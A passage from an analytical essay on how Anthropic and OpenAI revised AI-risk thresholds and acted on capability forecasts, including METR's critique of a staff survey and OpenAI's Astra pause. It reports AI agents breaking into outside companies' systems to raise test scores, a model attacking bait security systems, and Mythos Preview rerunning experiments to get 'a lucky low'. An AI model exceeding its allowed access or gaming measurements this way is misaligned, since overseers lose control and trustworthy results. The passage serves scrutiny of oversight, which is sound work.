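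Larkfield, the invented company in the first section, made the same mistake. To avoid it, Anthropic could have also checked the other eleven for odd combinations of answers, such as someone who called replacement unlikely but reported a very large speed-up. Staff estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30 percent to 700 percent.

Anthropic described itself as being in a "gray zone" where the distance to the AI R&D-4 threshold was unclear, and it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross it. It therefore prepared the document that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, an argument that the risks from a model with misaligned goals were acceptable. It published this document on February 10, within days of the release. The policy would also have required Anthropic's level 3 security standard, which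 the company already applied. If staff had answered yes in the survey, very little would have changed in practice, so it is less likely that anyone distorted the survey to save the release.

### What METR found when it read the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, as its main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report under a nondisclosure agreement and published its findings in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review is unusually useful because Anthropic let METR see the survey questions, which the public had not seen.

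The most serious problem METR found with the survey was the limited range of answer options. On the key question, the most skeptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the answers were compatible with any risk from zero to 50 percent. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in their own percentage. Either change would have distinguished between the two imaginary groups of sixteen above.

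The survey's wording also leaned toward a particular answer. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the safety level at stake, and staff were told in an opening statement that their answers were a main input on ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording a minor issue, and the statement about the survey's purpose was at least honest. But employees who read that the company doesn't expect a capability may hesitate to say that it already exists.

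METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. According to those summaries, one of the five people had never directly given the answer that Anthropic attributed to them. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

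Sixteen is also a small sample. If 17 percent of all Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain no yeses about one time in twenty (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). This also assumes that people judge such questions well, which METR doubted based on its own trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It especially doubted the judgment of staff who had spent little time with the model and had to guess how much future tools could improve it. Anthropic had deliberately included people outside its heaviest users, because enthusiasts may do work that is unusually easy to automate. This was sensible, but it makes the guesses about future tools harder to trust.

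METR also objected more broadly to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results, even if humans still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

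METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model, further information Anthropic had shared privately, and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original evidence.

The months of public use are good evidence that the model was safe to release, but nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released it. If most models are harmless, a company that releases one on thin evidence can usually point later to the absence of disaster. The February decision has to be judged on what Anthropic knew at the time, and METR found the published part of that inadequate.

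### Four versions of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Opus 4.6. Less than three weeks after the release, and before METR's review appeared, Anthropic replaced the threshold that the survey was about. It has revised the replacement twice since.

| Version | In force from | What counts as crossing the threshold | What was happening at the time |
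|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under this version in February 2026 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Anthropic's staff began using an early version of its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same day |
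| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend could lead to more acceleration | Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview five days later |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Replacement: unchanged. Progress: twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained past rate without AI's help, and more acceleration seems likely | The August Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15 |

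The two thresholds in version 2.2 dated from March 2025, when Anthropic split a single threshold to give more detail about the safeguards each level required. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company dropped fixed levels and committed to arguing each case on its merits.

Reading the table as a steady rise from replacing one junior researcher to replacing the whole research staff is a little unfair to Anthropic. Version 3.0 also introduced a threshold for models that could sabotage the company's work because staff rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems. Anthropic described this threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and believed that several of its past models already met it. The new threshold is easier to cross than AI R&D-4 and took over its main purpose, which was to trigger an argument about misaligned goals. The automated research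 threshold in version 3.0 is closer to the old AI R&D-5.

Anthropic presented the April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. Readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant AI progress. If the threshold had been about productivity, Opus 4.6 would already have reached it by the staff's estimates, since the median estimate in the February survey was that the model doubled a person's productivity. Anthropic's reading is the more natural one, though, because the original text referred to compressing two years of progress into one and did not mention productivity.

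The April revision also changed the baseline for measuring progress, which the company's explanation did not mention. Version 3.0 compared progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect today if AI were making no significant contribution to research. There is a good argument for this change. A company that hires more people and buys more chips will progress faster even if AI isn't speeding up its research, and that growth alone could trigger a threshold based on the historical rate. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate it, and a higher estimate makes the threshold harder to cross.

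Anthropic dealt with other matters in versions 3.2 and 3.3. It returned to this threshold in July, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The effect of the new comparison is easiest to see in symbols. Let r be the actual rate of progress, e the rate expected without AI's help, and f the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Under version 3.1, the doubling test was

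r ≥ 2e,

and under version 3.4 it is

r ≥ 2 · max(e, f).

The second condition is always at least as hard to meet as the first. If Anthropic expected 10 points of progress a year on some index and had once sustained 14, the requirement would rise from 20 points to 28. A year of 24 points would meet the first condition but not the second. The change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration also makes the requirement harder to meet.

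There are also reasonable arguments for the July wording. An estimate of progress without AI can easily be too low, and adding a rate that the company has achieved bases the comparison partly on a measurement. It also prevents a false alarm when progress returns to a pace that people once reached without AI. However, a company that wanted the earliest possible warning would not have chosen this wording.

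### The bend in the trend line

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's first hard case under the new threshold. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The company still had to assess whether it could automate AI research, because the main user for that purpose is Anthropic itself.

The old research tasks were no help, since the model exceeded the best human marks on nearly all of them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company introduced a new measurement, which was meant to show directly whether progress was speeding up. It adapted a method from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for combining many benchmarks into one score. The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form, a model of ability θ gets a score on a benchmark of difficulty b of about

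1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a controls how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With enough overlapping results, a computer can work out the abilities and difficulties together, even if no model has taken every test. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

Anthropic then plotted the scores of its record-setting models against time and fitted two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later. The later slope divided by the earlier slope gives a ratio, and a ratio of 2 means that the pace of progress has doubled. The same data can give different ratios depending on where the second line begins. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and the scores are 100, 104, 108, 112 and 120. Scores rose by 1 point a month until the last model. A line through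 the last two models rises by 2 points a month, which gives a ratio of 2. If the second line starts one model earlier, the best fit rises by 1.5 points a month, and if it starts two models earlier, by 1.3.

Anthropic tried three starting points and found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. It warned that the uncertainty was large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly and a different selection of benchmarks would have given a different score. To check whether the method makes every new model look like a break in the trend, Anthropic repeated the calculation as it would have come out at each earlier release. It concluded that the acceleration was real, but did not conclude that AI had caused it.

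Anthropic intended to use the measurement to rule out the possibility that AI was speeding up progress. If progress had not sped up at all, AI could not have been speeding it up. But the measurement showed acceleration, so the company could not rule this out and had to explain the acceleration in some other way. It gave four reasons why AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that it knew which advances had produced the gains, and that the people responsible had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. It had interviewed those people. It conceded that this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal valuable research, though it gave external reviewers more detail. The claim may well be true, and the researchers would know better than anyone, but like other people they have a reason to remember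 a discovery as their own.

Anthropic also argued that any acceleration leading up to Mythos Preview would have come from the models that helped to build it, so the measurement could not show what Mythos Preview itself would do. This is correct but not reassuring, because clear evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only with its successors. Since an expected doubling also counts toward crossing the threshold, Anthropic had to forecast that effect.

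The forecast came from another staff survey. On average (a geometric mean), technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because ideas also need computing power to test them. It reckoned that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. A simple model shows what that assumes. Suppose progress P depends on researchers' output U according to

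P = U^α.

If output must rise 40-fold to double the rate of progress, then α, the exponent relating output to progress, is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in output speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If α were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double it. The conclusion therefore depends on α being well below 0.5. Anthropic said it had used its best estimates and reported the result, but an outsider would need to see those estimates to judge how close the call was. If staff overestimate their own speed-up, the true effect is smaller than these figures suggest.

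The last of the four reasons was that early reports of major discoveries by the model had turned out to be exaggerated when checked. In some cases, the model had seemed to make a discovery independently but had actually carried out a human's plan competently. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up the positive claims, which "provides some selection bias". Contributions that nobody reported would not have been checked. The checking in the February survey was one-sided in the same way, but Anthropic did not point it out there.

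Anthropic also repeated the question about replacing an entry-level researcher, this time with 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already do the job, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it talked to these people, but it reported their answers without doing so. The published result rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, but in the original answers the share fell slightly, from 5 of 16 (31 percent) to 5 of 18 (28 percent). Since Mythos Preview was much the stronger model, the survey may be too crude to detect the difference. People may also expect more of a junior researcher as models take over the easier parts of the job.

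Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer. After extensive use inside the company, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and gave examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a better measurement by chance. It wrote in its reasoning, "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low."

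There was also some evidence that Mythos Preview could automate AI research. When an outside group gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that this work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. They thought the problem might be unusually easy to automate, because it was well defined and gave quick feedback, but they had also given the model too little time to run many experiments. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

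The cause of the bend matters beyond April because the wording Anthropic adopted in July sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress without AI's help. Suppose progress did double around Mythos Preview, the new pace lasts for three generations of models, and Anthropic continues to credit it to human research. That pace would become the baseline, and the threshold would rise to four times the older trend. If AI had contributed to the speedup, Anthropic would be measuring AI's effect against a baseline that already included it.

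### The August report

Anthropic's next full Risk Report came out in August 2026 and described the company's models as of July 15, one week after the new wording took effect. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. Anthropic again found that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

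These two positions are compatible, because Anthropic wanted the threshold to give warning early in a feedback loop, before progress became extreme. A model could therefore cross it while the immediate danger was still small. The disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a company that waits until it is sure a model has crossed it defeats the purpose of an early warning.

Crossing this threshold could also have required Anthropic to commission an external review. Under version 3.4, it must do so when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the report's public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Otherwise, the decision is largely Anthropic's, though since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so for the August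 report and thought it should at least do so next time.

### What the dates and consequences show

Anthropic's record is mixed on the four questions that the first section proposed for any licensing forecast. The company surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, so that forecast preceded the decision. The order is less clear for Mythos Preview. For automated research, the important decision is whether to let staff use a model widely inside the company. Anthropic allowed this on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, and published its assessment of automated research 42 days later. An earlier assessment may exist, but the published one draws on weeks of internal use, so it cannot have informed the decision to begin that use.

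Anthropic also did better with Opus 4.6 than with Mythos Preview at fixing the threshold before the results came in. For Opus 4.6, the definition of AI R&D-4 was almost a year old, although the survey had no pass mark. Anthropic adopted the definition it applied to Mythos Preview after the model had been in use for 37 days, when staff had already seen a great deal of what it could do. The company also chose the trend-line measurement for this assessment, without committing beforehand to what ratio would count as a crossing or where the second line should begin. In July, it changed the definition again, a week before the cutoff for the next report. None of this proves that the results influenced the wording. A full rewrite like version 3.0 presumably takes months to prepare, so it may have coincided with Mythos Preview's first day only by chance.

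The weakest answer is to the question of whether a different forecast could have stopped the plan. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Crossing AI R&D-5 would have required much more, since version 2.2 called for security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model. In version 3.0, Anthropic made comparable protection a recommendation for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. Crossing a threshold now obliges the company to do more security research, keep fuller records of its AI development and, in some cases, submit to external review. Anthropic would delay a model only under certain conditions, including that no competitor is close behind. Because these consequences are milder than a mandatory halt, Anthropic has less reason to bias the forecast, but an alarming forecast would also have less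 effect.

The 34 survey responses and the interviews about the bend all came from Anthropic employees, who had a stake in the answer. A separate team inside Anthropic criticized the Opus 4.6 assessment before the final decision. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, but METR published its review of the February report about three months after the release of Opus 4.6.

### Did the standard move, or was it a bad standard?

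A critic can make a strong case without assuming bad faith. In February, Anthropic predicted that a model would probably soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Later that month, it retired the threshold that the prediction concerned. Its next model was far stronger, and the company judged it by whether it could replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. When a measurement then suggested that the pace might have doubled, Anthropic attributed the speedup to humans, on evidence that the public could not examine. Three months later, it made the doubling test stricter. Anthropic gave a sensible explanation for each step, but a company can always find one for a revision it likes. A revision that made this threshold easier to cross would count against the critic. The best candidate is the rule in version 3.1 about replacing all research staff, but it adds little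 because models able to do so would almost certainly have doubled the pace already.

Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to warn of a feedback loop, and that replacing a junior researcher is a poor indicator of one. A model might do most of a junior researcher's work while computing power still limits progress, in which case it would cross the old threshold too early. It might also transform a few crucial tasks without being able to do a whole job, and so not cross the threshold at all. METR itself made the second point when it objected that full automation isn't necessary for dangerous acceleration. Anthropic also applied the old threshold's main safeguards whether or not a model had crossed it, and moved the concern about misaligned goals to a threshold that more models meet.

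Anthropic's candor also supports its account, since a company that only wanted a document to justify a release would not have disclosed so much. Nobody outside the company would have known about the eleven, three and two if Anthropic had not published them. It chose to introduce the trend line in the same assessment where the result looked bad, and it published the ratio of 4.3 along with the 1.86. It also told readers that its confidence was falling.

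The February and April revisions fit Anthropic's account reasonably well. The old threshold was a poor guide to acceleration, and the wording of version 3.0 needed clarifying. The July revision is harder to defend. It came after a measured bend in the trend, made the threshold strictly harder to cross, and took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic's models had to be judged against it. Publishing doubts does not resolve this concern, because readers can learn how uncertain a company is without being able to affect what it does. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion with little effort by reporting whether each new model would have crossed the earlier versions of the threshold as well as the current one.

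## When has a forecast slowed a company down?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times announced that a model was, or soon might be, too dangerous for their existing precautions, and have then added safeguards, restricted a product or stopped training. By contrast, Anthropic carried on after all three of its assessments of automated research. If every forecast ended that way, it would be fair to suspect that companies write them to justify their plans. Forecasts explain some of the decisions to add precautions or stop training well, but incidents explain others better, and the dates often show which explanation fits.

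### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it publicly warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3 safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards 87 days later, on May 22, as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon with Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

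Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and left it at level 2. This suggests that Anthropic used the test results to decide which model got the stronger safeguards, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have applied them to both.

The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations for weapons content as they happen. Anthropic had found that an early version added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls. But there is no public sign that any of this delayed the launch. Anthropic had been working toward level 3 since 2023 and had published its research on the classifiers months earlier. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect eight days before the launch, also made the security standard easier to meet, because level 3 security no longer had to stop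 theft by sophisticated insiders.

No incident came before the safeguards and no law required them, so the forecast is the best explanation for them. The forecast changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, but it probably didn't delay the release.

### OpenAI's warnings about biology and hacking

OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On June 18, it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, and described how it was preparing. On July 17, it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as High. As with Opus 4, this was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added one monitor to pick out conversations about biology and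 a second to judge whether their content was dangerous.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the June warning as an example of the company using its framework to manage a change in capability. The warning is less impressive as a prediction, because it came 29 days before the launch, when OpenAI was presumably already testing the agent. The February warning came five months before the launch and is better evidence of foresight, but neither warning appears to have delayed the agent.

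OpenAI did something similar with hacking. In December 2025 it warned that its new models would probably pose a High cybersecurity risk, and it planned to give qualifying defenders special access to stronger capabilities (Babu, 2025, *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk*). *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* (dig.watch) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. That rise made the forecast an easy one. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity about two months later, in February 2026.

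### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave up sales by not offering Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It instead offered the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the release.

Anthropic does not seem to have predicted the model's abilities. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the company had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation-state by March. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so the wording may be a little unkind. But by April Anthropic had to forecast the harm that would follow if anyone could buy the model, and it acted on that forecast without waiting for an incident.

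A company still gains a good deal from a restricted release. Anthropic's staff were already using the model, and the public learned from the announcement how strong it was. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does, but adds that at other times it is forced to act in ways that are not obvious. Governments can apply that kind of force. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This came too late to explain the Mythos decision, but it would have given both companies a reason to be careful later in the year.

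### What stopped training at OpenAI

In the case of Astra, which looks like the clearest example of a forecast stopping a company, OpenAI had stopped some of its training before it had the worrying test results.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to raise their test scores. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 30, chief executive Sam Altman was saying the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

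The Astra results arrived the following week. On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. In its August 18 account of the slowdown, OpenAI cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra. On September 1, however, OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. Given this later account and Altman's remark, the incident probably caused the two-week pause, and OpenAI would probably have paused without the Astra finding.

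Some of OpenAI's actions in August did follow directly from the finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting on August 18. It had already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. From August 7, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect what looks like a serious security violation, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

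OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer than the rest while it did smaller-scale training and tests. It restarted the run on August 28, about three weeks after the finding. The reason for this hold is harder to identify. The incident was a good reason to secure the training environment first, and the Astra results were a good reason not to build a stronger model until that was done. This is the closest OpenAI came to pausing training because of a prediction about a future model.

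The company also faced pressure from inside and outside. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and demanded a pause. In the letter, reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he reminded OpenAI of its promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had strong safeguards.

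Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on how one interprets its actions in the three and a half weeks after August 7. It continued some of Astra's development under tighter security, but it had not yet rated Astra Critical, so it could argue that the promise did not apply. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release. The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework therefore never delayed a model that the company had officially rated Critical.

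### The argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI could not argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

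OpenAI therefore based its case for release on a forecast that its safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing the model and from the model acting without permission.

Against misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

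1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and a refusal is only one of several barriers. OpenAI also runs classifiers on conversations, is stricter with accounts it considers risky, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. So the 59 percent is not an estimate of how often attackers would succeed, but it does show that the argument depends heavily on the other barriers, which are harder to sum up in one number.

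OpenAI built a test for unauthorized actions, modeled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, targeted those systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This was the right test to build after the incident, but it is less informative about failures that don't resemble the incident, because OpenAI had specifically trained Astra to respect security restrictions. Zero failures also don't rule out a low failure rate. If there were 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

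On September 1, OpenAI declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By early November, it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The finding of August 7 almost certainly delayed the release and made it more restricted. But Altman had made clear in August that he still meant to release Astra soon, and the finding did not force him to give up that plan.

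### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the decision did not follow an incident or any credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

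This is the only case here in which a company postponed the main training of a model before the model existed, with no incident of its own to explain the delay. The company had been thinking about incidents elsewhere, though. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face incident, as *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts.

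A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was responsible for much of the difference, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although the threshold uses a different baseline. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time, and did not present the delay as a consequence of crossing the threshold. This implies a forecast that the next model will be too capable for the present standard, but Anthropic has not published a predicted capability or a probability that anyone could check later.

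Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and one day's price can move for many reasons. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a fake pause was unlikely because an insider would expose it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they could probably answer that question by checking the training schedule from before the decision.

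### Why six weeks might mean two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

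The group uses a computer model in which AI systems help develop their successors, so progress speeds up further progress. The model simulates the future with and without a given restriction and compares the dates on which AI reaches certain levels of ability. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the group reports the middle one.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic is delaying pretraining but continuing its research. Staff can still look for better algorithms and improve existing models through later stages of training. Improvements to pretraining accumulate during the delay, and the company can use them all when pretraining resumes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang and warn that it allows rapid catch-up.

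A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how six weeks can shrink this far. Suppose the only thing Anthropic loses is the new model's help with research, and that this help would make research faster by a fraction s. Over 42 days, the company falls behind by 42s days of work at the old speed. Once it has the new model, it makes up that work at a speed of 1 + s, so the lasting delay is

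42s / (1 + s) days.

The delay is 2.4 days if the new model would speed up research by 6 percent, and 14 days if it would speed up research by 50 percent. Anyone who thinks a better pretrained model matters a lot for further progress should therefore expect a longer delay than the AI Futures Project does.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a less conspicuous measure that could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lifland estimates that if the company did this the whole time AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model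 and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei's six-week delay can still serve Anthropic's stated aim, which is to have better security and alignment in place before it trains this particular model. If the security team needs six more weeks to make the weights hard to steal, it gets all six. The AI Futures Project is instead estimating how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who hopes the delay will give governments time to prepare for much stronger AI should therefore use the estimate of two or three days, or something not much longer.

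### Safeguards are easier to trigger than a stop

For Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the company acted on modest evidence by switching on safeguards that it had already built or nearly built. When a company stopped training, it did so after an incident or for a period that it chose itself. Companies seem more likely to act on a forecast when the safeguards it would require are nearly ready.

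A company doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Suppose it acts on a warning whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If p is the probability that the warning is right, H is the harm that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting, the company acts when

p > C / H.

Suppose the harm from a catastrophe, H, is 100. If nearly finished safeguards cost 2, a probability of catastrophe just above 2 percent is enough to justify them. If a long halt costs 60, the company will want a probability above 60 percent, and it may not have evidence that strong until the model exists or something has gone wrong. A company that counts only its own losses will also set H too low, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

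The readiness of safeguards could also affect when a company announces that it can no longer rule out a danger, since this may be easier to admit once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's September announcement fits that pattern, because the company rated Astra as Critical only when it was also ready to defend a release. But the timing would look much the same from outside if a forecast had prompted the company to start building safeguards a year early, so that they were ready in time and the launch did not slip. Anthropic's work toward level 3 from 2023 onward is a fair example, because it had to spend the money long before Opus 4 existed. Comparing the date of the first internal warning with the date when work on the safeguards began would help distinguish the two explanations, but companies rarely publish either date.

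Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public when it didn't have safeguards ready for general use, but still used the model in its own research. More recently, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Withholding a product costs revenue but doesn't necessarily slow the development of the next model, whereas stopping training does. This may be why companies have been quicker to limit releases than to stop training.

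Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was not satisfied with the pauses in the summer of 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one way to get closer to that. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a limit of this kind could stop a training run at a number fixed beforehand. No run was stopped that way in any of these cases.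 But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused that summer, so a limit on loss alone would have let that training continue.

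## Do predictions about rivals justify going ahead?

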